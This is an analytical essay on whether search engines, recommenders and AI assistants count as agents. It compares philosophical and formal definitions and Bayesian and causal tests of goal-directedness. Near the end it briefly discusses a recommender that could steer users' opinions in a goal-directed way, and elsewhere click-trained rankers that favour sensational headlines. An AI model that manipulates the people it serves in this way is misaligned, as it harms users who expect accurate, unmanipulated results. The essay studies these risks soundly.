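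### Who people think is acting

People who are polite to a computer could be responding to the machine or to whoever programmed it. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, ran two experiments to find out which. In one, every participant had an identical interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, although the label should make no difference if people have the programmer in mind anyway. The other experiment replaced the programmer with a "networker", another unseen person, and the groups again differed.

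Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer as an independent source of information. But both groups had a label, so the results show less clearly what people assume without one. Paul Dourish, a computer scientist, raised a related doubt in his review of *The Media Equation*, a book on this line of research. If an article annoys him and he crumples the newspaper, he does not think he is reacting to the newspaper as a social actor. Someone who swears at Google may likewise have its employees in mind.

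People treat brands similarly. *Brands as intentional agents framework* (Kervyn, Fiske and Malone, 2012) starts from the finding that people judge social groups by whether they mean well and whether they can carry out their intentions. To test whether the same holds for brands, the researchers asked American adults online to read about a fictional "Brand A". The descriptions varied in whether the brand had good intentions towards ordinary people and in how able it was. Participants then rated their impressions, emotions and interest in buying. Of 14 predictions, 12 held. Good intentions and high ability each increased the wish to buy, but intentions had no effect on pity or envy.

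A second study covered 16 well-known brands. A statistical analysis sorted them much as the researchers expected, with Coca-Cola among the brands that seemed able and well-intentioned, and Rolex among those that seemed able but less well-intentioned. Kervyn and colleagues do not report how many people took part in either study. Because the questionnaire asked people to rate a brand's intentions, the results also don't show whether people would have mentioned intentions unprompted.

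A name can change these judgements even when nothing else differs. Kervyn and colleagues describe an experiment by Aaker, Vohs and Mogilner in which everyone saw a web page selling the same bag, but the address ended in ".org" for half of them and ".com" for the rest. The ".org" group rated the company as warmer and less competent.

People seem to attribute only some mental states to companies themselves. In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about a fictional "Acme Corp." from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, report the scores and their own replication with 51 University of Pittsburgh students.

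| Kind of sentence about Acme | Example | Average scores in 2008 | Average scores in the repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, intentions and decisions | Acme intends to release a new product | 5.2 to 6.6 | 5.6 to 6.5 |
| Feelings and experiences | Acme is feeling excruciating pain | 2.1 to 4.7 | 1.6 to 4.0 |

Knobe and Prinz inferred that people think companies lack conscious experience. Sytsma and Machery's simpler explanation is that people may reject "Acme is in pain" because a company cannot wince or cry out. In a separate test with 22 people, sentences about Acme eating a burrito or walking the dog scored between 1.2 and 2.0, while sentences about it suing a rival or building a factory scored above 6.

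Knobe (2011), in *Finding the Mind in the Body*, cites studies that count against this explanation. When people imagined a robot that behaved exactly like a human, they still accepted that it had beliefs but not that it felt happy. For the question of agency, this dispute matters less than the fact that, in both sets of results, people readily describe a company as believing and intending things.

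A sentence can sound natural without anyone taking it literally, as "the market is nervous" does. Knobe and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they read sentences about companies' intentions, and found activity in regions that researchers associate with thinking about other minds. This is some evidence that such sentences are more than loose talk, but people could process a metaphor in the same way.

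People seem more willing to attribute consciousness to chatbots than to companies. *The Language Trap* cites a 2024 survey by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which two thirds of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. The survey and the Acme studies asked different questions, so their numbers are not comparable. Still, a person might deny that Google the company feels anything and be less sure about the program that talks to her in AI Mode. The people Wang and colleagues interviewed disagreed about Gemini, so even the boundary between the company and the program is unsettled.

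Sellers may have reasons to encourage such impressions. *Understanding Consumer Purchase Intention in Virtual Live Streaming* (2026) proposes that shoppers will be more willing to buy if they perceive more agency in a computer-generated sales host. But "agency" here mostly means competence, such as understanding what a customer needs. A shopper could think a host is highly competent without believing it has goals of its own.

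### From a name to an agent

These studies are evidence about users, and people treating a system as an agent does not make it one. One of the 16 names in the brand study was "public transportation". People rated its intentions as they rated Coca-Cola's, but it is a category of services with many operators, not a single organisation that could have intentions. By the time Kervyn de Meerendré, Fiske and Malone reviewed research on the framework a decade later, researchers had also applied it to countries as travel destinations. If people attribute intentions to things like these, the fact that they also attribute them to Google is weak evidence that Google Search has any.

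Some philosophers think users are right about chatbots. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends "realism about characters", the view that the characters people meet in chatbot conversations exist and are intelligible as having minds. The paper contrasts this with the view, which it attributes to Birch, that the characters are illusory. The realist case depends partly on whether a character's apparent beliefs and desires stay continuous over a conversation, which an observer can check, and not on how many people believe the character is real. A list of ten links presents no such character, so the argument could apply to AI Mode without applying to ordinary ranking.

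A better argument for the importance of names is that they give companies an incentive to behave consistently. Customers remember what a company did under a name, and Kervyn and colleagues found that a brand's perceived intentions predicted loyalty beyond what its perceived ability predicted. A company that seems ill-intentioned can therefore expect to lose business, so its managers have a reason to make everything under the name behave consistently. Over time, separate parts may act more like one thing. Toyota's choice to sell luxury cars as Lexus fits this account. Kervyn and colleagues suggest that the company needed a second name because it wanted to project two very different images.

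This is a fair argument about companies, and it bears on whether groups of people can be agents, but it is weaker for software. When Google gets a bad reputation, its employees respond and may change the ranker, which does not respond by itself. The pressure is therefore a better reason to treat the company as an agent, or the company together with its software. The pressure also depends on customers having somewhere else to go. Google has about 91% of searches, and a dissatisfied user who moves to Startpage still gets Google's results.

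Besides, consistent behaviour doesn't settle whether a system is an agent, though it is some reason to count the system as one thing rather than many. Campbell's, another brand in the study, can sell soup that tastes the same every year, but nobody thinks this means the soup has goals.

In software built on language models, a description can influence behaviour more directly because it is part of the input. An information agent whose prompt describes it as a cautious shopping assistant may run different searches from one described as a bargain hunter. Relabelling Navboost would not change its behaviour, because the click data in its table would stay the same. But even a language model may not behave as its prompt describes. If engineers write that an information agent plans ahead, the woman will still have to check whether it tries other dates when the first search finds nothing under $500.

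## Choosing a definition of agent

Some definitions of "agent" cover almost every computer program, and others cover little besides living things. Google Search meets some of these definitions but not others. To compare them fairly, this section applies each one to the same system, the whole running search engine, which includes the crawler, the click logs and the programs that train its models, but not Google's employees or users.

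The word "agent" has two everyday meanings. An agent can be anyone who acts, or someone who acts for another person with permission, as an estate agent does. Google's "information agents" are agents in the second sense if they do what Google says they do. The definitions below concern the first sense, because anyone who is an agent in the second sense must also be one in the first.

### Sensing and acting

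The best-known definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent is anything that an observer can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as a robot's arm. Google Search easily meets this definition because it takes in queries and web pages and returns results.

Franklin and Graesser object in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1996) that nearly all other software meets this definition too. If the environment is whatever supplies the input and receives the output, then taking input is sensing, producing output is acting, and every program is an agent. Their standard example is a payroll program, and the ad auction would also qualify.

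Russell and Norvig write that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems, not a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. This suits a textbook, since a student can ask what any program senses and what it can do. But under this definition, calling Google Search an agent tells us almost nothing about it, because any search engine would be one.

### Affecting what comes next

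Franklin and Graesser define an agent more narrowly, as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. The payroll program is not an agent by this definition because its payments do not normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. A spelling checker that runs on command is excluded for the same reasons. One that corrects mistakes as a person types might qualify, although it does the same task.

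Google Search contains both kinds of program. A single run of the ranking software is like a payroll program in that it takes a query, returns a list and ends. The whole search engine is more like the spelling checker that monitors typing, because its results influence what people click, and those clicks enter Navboost and the training data and change later results. The crawler also keeps running when nobody is searching.

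Whether a system is an agent depends on its surroundings as well as its software. Franklin and Graesser hold that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in a dark room. Similarly, a copy of Google's software on a machine with no users and no connection to the web could still rank pages from a stored index. But its results would not affect its later inputs, so it would not be an agent, even with the same code.

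Franklin and Graesser also list what a description of an agent should include. Here is an attempt for Google Search:

| Item | Google Search |
|---|---|
| Environment | The web, the people who search and the advertisers |
| Senses | The crawler and the records of queries and clicks |
| Actions | Fetching pages, arranging results and showing ads |
| Drives | Perhaps relevance, revenue or both |
| How it selects actions | Several components each settle part of the page |

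The last two rows are hard to fill in. The public evidence shows objectives for particular components but no single objective for the whole system, and no one component selects the whole page. The system could still be an agent, because Franklin and Graesser allow agents with distributed control, but an observer who cannot fill in these rows has not yet explained what makes it one.

The definition is still broad enough to include thermostats and bacteria. Franklin and Graesser accept this, but say the class is probably too large to be useful without further conditions.

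### Learning from the results

A definition of agent could also require learning. Some researchers who study how software influences its users define a learning agent as a program that uses a model of its environment to pursue a goal and updates the model with new information. An ordinary thermostat does not qualify because it has no model to update. For a recommender system, the environment is largely the user's behaviour. The program chooses what to show, then uses the user's response both to measure its success and to inform its next choice.

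The earlier Paris example shows how a model can change while a goal stays the same. The ranking component put the Texas page first, despite a 0.6 probability that the user wanted France, because a click on the Texas page was worth twice as much. Suppose it treats that probability as if it came from ten past searches, six of them for France. It then receives data from 100 more searches, 90 of them for France. The new probability is (6 + 90) ÷ (10 + 100), or about 0.87.

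| Action | Expected utility before | Expected utility after |
|---|---|---|
| Put France first | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Put Texas first | 0.80 | 0.25 |

France now comes first, although nobody has changed the value of a click. An engineer who saw only the new order might think someone had corrected the goal.

This definition can also fit a combination of parts when it fits none of them separately. The ad auction doesn't learn, and the click predictor takes no action. Together they have a model that improves with new clicks, and they use it to select the ad with the highest expected value, so the pair has a better claim to be a learning agent than either part alone.

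The whole search engine probably passes, but it is debatable who does the learning. RankEmbed changes when Google trains it on new data, and employees decide which changes to launch. The system learns if it persists through these launches, but if each launch creates a new system, it is more accurate to say that Google's staff learn and build a better search engine. Navboost is a clearer case, though adding records to a table is a very simple kind of learning.

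Search engines also can't easily distinguish success from failure, because people leave both when they find the right page and when they give up. A video service, by contrast, can count an extra hour of viewing as success, at least for its own purposes.

### Doing better than chance

A related definition puts more weight on performance. A system is an agent if it can choose among actions and its choice affects something in the environment. It is autonomous if internal states shaped by its present and past interactions, rather than an outside controller, determine the choice. It is goal-driven if an observer can model it as choosing by expected utility and it achieves some outcome more often than random choices would. It does not have to choose the best action.

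Suppose a results page has ten links, and the woman in Chicago needs one of them. A random order would put that link first one time in ten. If Google puts it first four times in ten, it does much better than chance. No employee picks the order for her query, so the choice is also autonomous in this sense. Google Search therefore meets the definition if its real performance resembles these invented numbers.

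The weak point is the phrase "some outcome", because anyone who watches what a system does and then calls the result its goal will find that it always succeeds. For example, a program that sorted results alphabetically would do far better than chance at putting names that begin with A first. This program fails the condition of autonomy because past interactions don't affect it, but goals can be assigned in the same way to systems that meet that condition.

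The management theorist Stafford Beer came close to making this a principle with his slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does. The slogan is a useful warning against taking a company's mission statement at face value. Taken literally, though, it implies that a system can never malfunction. If a bug sent every user to pages about Texas, doing that would become the search engine's purpose.

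As with utility functions, the remedy is to name the goal beforehand. Even then, more than one goal may fit. Google Search very probably does better than chance at both finding relevant pages and earning money from ads, so the test alone cannot show which goal it pursues.

### Choosing a level of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give three conditions for being an agent:

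- Interactivity means that the system changes its state in response to a stimulus.
- Autonomy means that it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability means that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A system's state is its condition at a given moment, including any data it holds. Autonomy here concerns what causes that state to change, unlike the goal-driven definition, which is about what determines a system's choices.

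Floridi and Sanders add that a system meets these conditions only relative to a "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to consider. A user and an engineer consider different features of the same search engine.

| Condition | For the user | For the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | Results appear when she searches | A query adds to the logs and produces a page |
| Autonomy | Results change overnight although she has done nothing | A timer, a new web page or someone else's click explains each change |
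| Adaptability | The same query gets different treatment after a few months | The same program reads a table with new numbers in it |

Google Search meets all three conditions at the user's level, but at the engineer's level it clearly meets only the interactivity condition. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, also separates the user's view from the designer's. For the designer, it matters a good deal whether a program can modify the table that controls its behaviour.

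Two engineers could describe the same software, Navboost, and disagree about whether its rules change. One who counts its click table as data will say that the rules never change and only the table's contents do. The other could count the table as part of the rules, since it helps determine which page comes first, and would then say that the rules change every day.

One objection is that this makes agency depend on ignorance. Someone who doesn't know about the timer in an email program may think the program decides on its own to send a message at nine o'clock. Floridi and Sanders can answer that the observer must state the level, and that some levels suit a purpose better than others. For example, a woman deciding whether to delete her search history needs to know how her results change, not which server changed them. But then two people who disagree about whether Google Search is an agent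 may just be using different levels, without disagreeing about Google Search itself. Abel and colleagues made a similar argument about frames.

### Norms of its own

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde propose a much stricter definition in *Defining Agency* (2009), which draws on the study of living things. Under their definition, an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to do so. It must regulate its interactions with the environment instead of only undergoing them. It must also act by its own norms, meaning that its actions can go well or badly for the system itself.

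A bacterium qualifies as an agent because it builds the membrane that separates it from the water, swims towards food, and dies if it finds none. A thermostat does not qualify, because a cold room is bad for the people in it but makes no difference to the thermostat.

Google Search also fails, although in a loose sense it helps to maintain the conditions it depends on. Good results attract users, whose clicks improve the results, which attract more users. But the company pays for the electricity, replaces broken machines and decides where one system ends and another begins. It could close an excellent search engine or keep a poor one running for years. Bad results harm users and Google's business, but nothing suggests that they harm the ranking system itself.

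A drawback of this definition is that it excludes machines that most people would call agents, such as a robot that plans its own route and runs errands all day. Whether the robot maintains itself hardly matters for predicting where it will go next, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether anything can be good or bad for the robot.

### A recent alternative

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) requires an agent to have more than feedback and goal-seeking, but not anything like life. Ferreira lists five requirements: standing intent, perception of its situation, an appraisal of what matters, selection of behaviour within constraints, and feedback that changes what it does later. A system that lacks any of these is not an agent, however capable it is. The proposal is purely theoretical.

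Google Search plausibly has three of the five. It perceives queries and pages, gets feedback from clicks, and selects within limits, such as the rule that advertisers cannot buy a place among the ordinary results. Appraisal is less clear, because Ferreira requires an evaluation that draws on more than the current input and weighs how much something matters. Ranking uses stored data and gives graded scores, but it scores pages rather than assessing whether the woman's situation calls for a response.

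Standing intent is the biggest obstacle. For Ferreira, an intention has a target, a priority, and conditions for keeping it or giving it up. Once the results page has loaded, no part of ordinary ranking remains committed to getting the woman to Paris. The crawler might be an exception because it keeps the index up to date day after day, but it is hard to say whether that is a commitment or merely a job that runs continuously. The answer for the whole search engine is therefore at most "perhaps".

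### The objection that a search engine is only a tool

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain the difference between tools and agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a 2012 essay. A tool works out an answer and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does when it scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to follow it. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky also classed Google Search as a tool.

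Franklin and Graesser offer him some support, observing that agents such as animals and mobile robots need nobody else to interpret and use their output. A search engine's list of links, by contrast, does not help the woman get to Paris until she reads it and clicks on something.

The search engine makes most of the choice before the woman makes hers, because she cannot compare her ten links with every other page in the index the way a driver can compare three routes on a map. One reply is that displaying results is therefore already an action. But selecting what to show is not enough to make something an agent, since a printed guidebook, which is not an agent, also leaves out most of the hotels in Paris.

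Feedback is a better reason to doubt the objection. In Karnofsky's description, a route's score depends on things like distance and traffic, not on how the driver will react to it. But when a ranker learns from clicks, its scores do depend on how people react. Training can then favour whatever makes people click, including misleading titles, even if nobody at Google intended that. "It computes an answer and displays it" accurately describes each search, but it leaves out how training shaped the answer.

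The writer Gwern Branwen made a different reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that systems that can act are more useful than those that only advise, and that they can learn better by choosing what to try. Companies therefore have a reason to turn their tools into agents. Google's automated calls to businesses fit this prediction, because the program speaks without the user approving each sentence. But Branwen's argument is about which products will succeed, and it gives no reason to call a list of links an agent today.

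So Karnofsky's objection is persuasive about a single search, but much less persuasive about the search engine over several months, when the reactions of millions of people change what it shows.

### Watching the web unprompted

The description of software as a tool fits best when the software responds directly to a person's request. An information agent, however, can contact a user weeks after she made her request. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, whose definition Franklin and Graesser quote, expect an agent to be "pro-active", taking the initiative in pursuing its goals.

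Running without a prompt is not enough for initiative, as the earlier price alert example showed. Ferreira calls behaviour commanded if it carries out a current instruction, triggered if a fixed condition directly produces it, and proactive if the system itself judges that the situation calls for it. A system that runs on a timer can still show initiative if the timer only starts the judging and does not determine the outcome.

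The woman asked to hear about return flights to Paris under $500. A simple alert that sends her a message when the fare reaches $499 is showing triggered behaviour. A program would be showing initiative if, after weighing what she would want, it told her about a $505 flight on her preferred day and left out a $480 flight with two overnight stops.

On Ferreira's account, not sending a message can also count as behaviour, if the program considered sending one and decided against it. But a program that decided against it looks exactly like one that missed the fare or crashed. The woman could tell them apart only if the program kept a record of what it had considered.

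Google's information agents reportedly work out for themselves which changes should prompt an update. They may keep judging what matters as new fares appear, or they may plan once, set a few conditions and then behave like an ordinary alert. The published descriptions don't make clear which, though a test with fares just above and below the fare limit would help.

Either way, information agents do little to strengthen the case that Google Search as a whole is an agent. An information agent may take the initiative for one user while the ranking software still runs only in response to queries. The case for the whole system would be stronger if a component, such as an orchestrator, decided what needed attention across it.

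### Whether a goal set by the provider can be the system's own

Defenders of the goal-driven definition hold that autonomy depends on who chooses the actions, regardless of where the goal came from. They use the American eel to answer the objection that Google's ranking components may only serve Google's goals, since its engineers choose what the components learn to increase. Adult eels migrate to the Sargasso Sea in the North Atlantic. No eel chose that destination, but each has to find its own way there, and its movements depend on the conditions it meets.

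Franklin and Graesser agree that a goal can be an agent's own even if a designer put it there. They test the idea with an imaginary agent whose only drive is to do whatever George tells it. Because that drive leads it to consult and obey George, in their view it still acts autonomously in pursuit of its own agenda. They admit that such an agent is a borderline case under the definition. It is also quite similar to a program that pursues whatever objective head office last gave it.

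The eel example does show at least that a goal from outside doesn't rule out agency. If it did, hunger would rule out most of what animals do. But eels and search engines differ in two ways. Google's managers want something from their search engine, while evolution has no intentions about eels reaching the Sargasso Sea. Google could also give a ranking component a new objective by editing a file, and after retraining the component would pursue it just as well, but nobody can change an eel's destination that way.

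A courier is a closer match to a ranking component than an eel is. The employer sets the destination and can change it halfway, and the courier still chooses the streets. But the courier has other goals, such as getting home for dinner, and can refuse the job, whereas a ranking component would have no goal left if Google removed its objective.

Ferreira classifies agents by whether someone has the power to change their goal, not by where the goal came from. An agent is "delegated" if someone has authorised it to act on their behalf and can withdraw that authority, and "autonomous" only if nobody can. This is a much stricter use of "autonomous" than the usual one. A self-driving car, for instance, is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. A system is not delegated merely because its owner can switch it off, since the owner may not have given it any task.

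By this standard, Google Search acts for Google, which sets its objectives and keeps revising them. The information agent is more complicated. It acts for the woman because she gave it a task and can cancel it, but Google controls the software that interprets the task. Choosing English as her search language would not make her the principal, the person a delegated agent acts for, because that choice only adjusts an existing service.

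Sometimes a system also pursues something that nobody asked for. A ranker that learns from clicks might come to favour sensational headlines, although Google wants useful results and the users want accurate ones. This need not be the ranker's own goal just because it is nobody else's, as an arrow that misses its target does not have a different target. The pattern would look less like a simple error if the ranker kept promoting new sensational pages after Google removed the old ones.

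A goal set by the provider can therefore be the system's own in the limited sense that the system uses it to choose among actions without anyone directing each choice. Google Search seems to have goals in this sense. There is no evidence that it has goals it would defend or benefit from achieving, the kind that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require.

### Verdicts on three systems

The table applies the definitions to a search engine that returns only links, a recommender that picks the next video, and an assistant that splits a task among sub-agents. In these examples, the search engine and the recommender learn from users' behaviour, and the assistant works on a request for several days.

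| Definition | Links-only search engine | Video recommender | Assistant with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and acting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes, if the crawler and click records are inside the boundary | Yes | Yes, while the task lasts |
| Learning agent | Yes, if training is part of the system | Yes | Unclear, since its notes may change while its model does not |
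| Goal-driven, better than chance | Yes, for a goal named beforehand | Yes, for example for viewing time | Yes, if it completes tasks better than chance |
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes for a user, doubtful for an engineer | Yes for a user, doubtful for an engineer | Yes for a user, and for an engineer only if it can change its own rules |
| Ferreira | Doubtful, for lack of standing intent | Doubtful, for the same reason | Probably, if it weighs what matters and revises its plans |
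| Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde | No | No | No |

The definitions run roughly from weak to strict, but a system can fail one and still pass a stricter one. An assistant whose underlying model never changes might fail as a learning agent and still meet all five of Ferreira's requirements. The entry for Franklin and Graesser also depends on the assistant's parts staying together. They describe scheduling programs that gather to arrange one meeting and then disperse, and they do not count such a group as a single agent because it does not persist.

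All three systems get the same verdict in the top and bottom rows, so those rows don't distinguish them. The choice among the other rows depends on the reason for asking. Someone who wants to know who can redirect a system will learn most from Ferreira's distinction between delegated and autonomous agents. An engineer deciding whether old test results still apply should care more about whether the system learns.

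The goal-driven definition is the best choice for predicting what a search engine will do. It is close to the working definition but adds a standard that a system can fail to meet. Even a search engine that only returns links is an agent under this definition, though in a minimal sense that doesn't imply it understands or wants anything.

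## Testing whether calling it an agent predicts more

Calling a search engine an agent is useful only if it helps someone predict what the search engine will do. The alternative is a device description, which gives a fixed rule from inputs to outputs and mentions no goals. "It returns pages that contain the words in the query" is a device description, and "it is trying to get people to click" is an agent description. To choose between them, an observer has to find situations where their predictions differ.

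### The intentional stance and the light switch

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Under the physical stance, an observer predicts from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Under the design stance, she assumes it works as its designer intended, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring. Under the intentional stance, she expects it to do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true.

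*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a falling stone and a network from the Go-playing program AlphaGo to illustrate that the best stance depends on the thing being described. Someone who says that the stone "wants to reach the ground" still has to explain why it follows a curve, while Newton's laws give the curve directly. The AlphaGo network picks strong moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

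An agent description can also be consistent and add nothing. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham illustrated this with a light switch in *Agent-Oriented Programming* (1993). Suppose the switch is a very cooperative agent that can pass current whenever it likes, and does so exactly when it believes someone wants the light on. People flick it to tell it what they want. This story fits everything a working switch does, but anyone who has used a switch already has a simpler account that makes the same predictions.

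Researchers disagree about what it shows when describing a system as an agent helps predict its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the view that a system has a belief to the extent that modelling it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes the weaker claim that such usefulness is good evidence of real agency. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats modelling a system as an agent as optional, and holds that an observer can generally do so in many ways for the same system. One person might therefore model Google Search as seeking clicks and another as seeking relevance, both with some success.

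### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's contrast into a calculation with four steps:

1. List the possible device rules. Each rule gives a probability for the system's next output, based on what it has received and done so far.
2. List the possible goals. For each goal, work out which actions serve it best, and assume that the system usually takes one of them but sometimes makes a mistake.
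3. Calculate how probable the observed behaviour is under each list, averaging over the rules or goals in it.
4. Use Bayes' rule to turn these results into the probability that the system is an agent.

If both kinds of description start out equally probable, the last step is:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The test used a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it, which still allowed more than 100 trillion rules. The agent descriptions had just four goals, one for each balloon. In the table, a lower score means the description made the path more probable.

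| Path | Device score | Agent score | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Nearly 0 |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Nearly 0 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Over 0.99 |
| To a balloon by a long detour | 83.5 | 72.0 | Over 0.99 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Over 0.99 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

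The detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the triangle still came out as an agent because a triangle following simple rules would rarely reach that balloon. The path that changed direction came out as an agent only because the researchers allowed agents to switch goals. When they didn't allow this, its agent score was 92.1 and it came out as a device. An observer who considers too few goals can therefore miss an agent.

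The formula gave the random path a 0.92 probability of being a device, although neither the agent nor the device description predicted it well. The formula compares only these two descriptions, so a high probability for one may just mean that the other predicted even worse.

### Ten days of rankings

The same reasoning works for a ranker that has to put one of two pages first. Suppose page A gets more clicks for five days and the ranker puts A first each day. Then B gets more clicks for five days, and the ranker puts B first. Consider two hypotheses:

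- The ranker has a fixed habit: it shows A first with probability 0.9.
- The ranker seeks clicks: it shows the more-clicked page first with probability 0.9.

| | Fixed habit | Seeks clicks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After day five | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 1 |
| After day ten | 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0000059 | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 | 59,049 |

The two hypotheses fit the first five days equally well because both predicted A every time. Their predictions differ from day six, and each day then multiplies the odds in favor of the second by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. If they started out equally probable, the second is 59,049 times as probable as the first after day ten. A thousand more days like the first five would not have changed those odds, so an observer needs varied conditions more than a lot of data.

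The example also assumes that the clicks came first, but B may have become popular because the ranker promoted it. A ranker that followed a timetable, with A for five days and then B, could have produced the same record. To rule this out, the observer would have to change the clicks herself and see whether the ranking changed in response.

### A rule that reads the click table

One device rule is "Look up both pages in the click table, and put the one with more clicks first with probability 0.9." It mentions no goal, but it gives the ten days the same probability, 0.9¹⁰, as the hypothesis that the ranker seeks clicks. More days of the same kind won't help the observer choose between the two, because their predictions are identical every day. She can favor one only if she thought it was more probable beforehand.

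A common way to set these starting probabilities is to favour simpler descriptions. One version assigns a weight of 2 to the power of −L to a description that is L bits long, so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose the device rule takes 20 bits and the goal hypothesis takes 23. The device rule then starts out 2³, or 8, times as likely as the goal hypothesis. But in a language with a very short expression for "seeks clicks", the goal hypothesis might take only 18 bits and start out 4 times as likely as the device rule, even though the ranker's behaviour is the same.

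The main objection to testing for agency by prediction is that every ranker is a program, so some rule from inputs to outputs describes it completely. If each successful agent description has a device description that predicts just as well, successful predictions alone can never show that the system is an agent rather than a device.

Orseau and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that a device description can include an interpreter, a program that takes any goal and works out the behaviour that would serve it. Any agent can therefore be redescribed as a device, with a description that is longer by at most the length of the interpreter. They suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to run, which counts against such devices because they have to do all the planning. But this penalty doesn't apply to the planning in agent descriptions, so almost everything might then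 look like an agent, and they propose an extra penalty on goals to compensate. They do not claim that one set of penalties is correct. They treat the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's knowledge and assumptions.

That position is consistent, but it means that two people with the same evidence can disagree about Google Search without either being mistaken. Comparing the lengths of the descriptions doesn't settle the disagreement, because "it wants clicks" is about as long as an equally rough device description, such as "it favours pages that people clicked on before". AlphaGo's goal is much shorter than its list of numbers, and the same is probably true of a large ranking model, but that compares a rough description with an exact one.

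### Changing the consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) answer the objection by changing the test. They define agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not qualify, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. They argue that Orseau and colleagues' method could wrongly classify such a rock as an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does.

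Their basic example is a mouse that can step left or right on an icy floor. It goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with this probability:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

A mouse that steps left gets the cheese with probability 0.30, and one that steps right gets it with probability 0.70. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these probabilities swap. A mouse that starts stepping left once it has had time to learn about the change is behaving as an agent.

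In the full procedure, the experimenter changes one part of the situation at a time and records which changes alter how the system chooses. As a control, the experimenter also cuts off all the effects of the system's choices. A system that chooses for the sake of those effects should then stop responding to changes in them, because its choices no longer make any difference.

The rule that reads the click table fails this control. Suppose Google shows people the two pages in random order while the ranker continues to produce rankings that nobody sees. The rule still follows the click table as it changes, even though its rankings can no longer affect clicks, so it responds to clicks but does not choose rankings in order to get them.

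A different change also separates the rule from a ranker that pursues total clicks. Suppose people who see A first open it and leave, but many people who see B first go on to open both pages:

| | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B first | 80 | 70 | 150 |

These numbers are invented. A gets more clicks in either order, so the table rule keeps putting it first. A ranker that pursues total clicks would try both orders and then put B first.

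A defender of device descriptions could now write a rule that fits the new behaviour perfectly, in which the ranker records the total for each order and picks the order with the higher total. But a ranker that follows this rule compares the effects of its own actions and chooses the better one, which is what Kenton and colleagues mean by an agent. The two sides then agree about everything the ranker would do and disagree only about what to call it. This seems to me the best available answer to the objection, because it allows a system to be both a mechanism and an agent.

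Kenton and colleagues worked through small examples, without experiments on real systems, and proved that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals if five assumptions hold. One assumption is that agents always choose the best available option once they know about a change. Real rankers don't always do this, so a ranker that fails to adapt may not have learned enough yet.

Kenton and colleagues give an example close to search. Other researchers had proposed training a recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of on actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that this can fail if the model is built from past click data, as such models often are. A change in how people react to recommendations would then change the model, which would change what the recommender shows. The recommender could still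 be steering its users in a goal-directed way.

### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. An observer picks a decision and an outcome it might serve. She then works out how agents of every level of skill would pursue that outcome, from random to perfect, and finds the level that best predicts the actual behaviour. The score is how much better this prediction does than a random guess:

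score = average log probability under the best prediction − log probability under a random guess

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads towards the cheese 80% of the time. The score is (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always heads towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. By the same formula, a ranker that puts the more popular of two pages first 90% of the time would score about 0.37.

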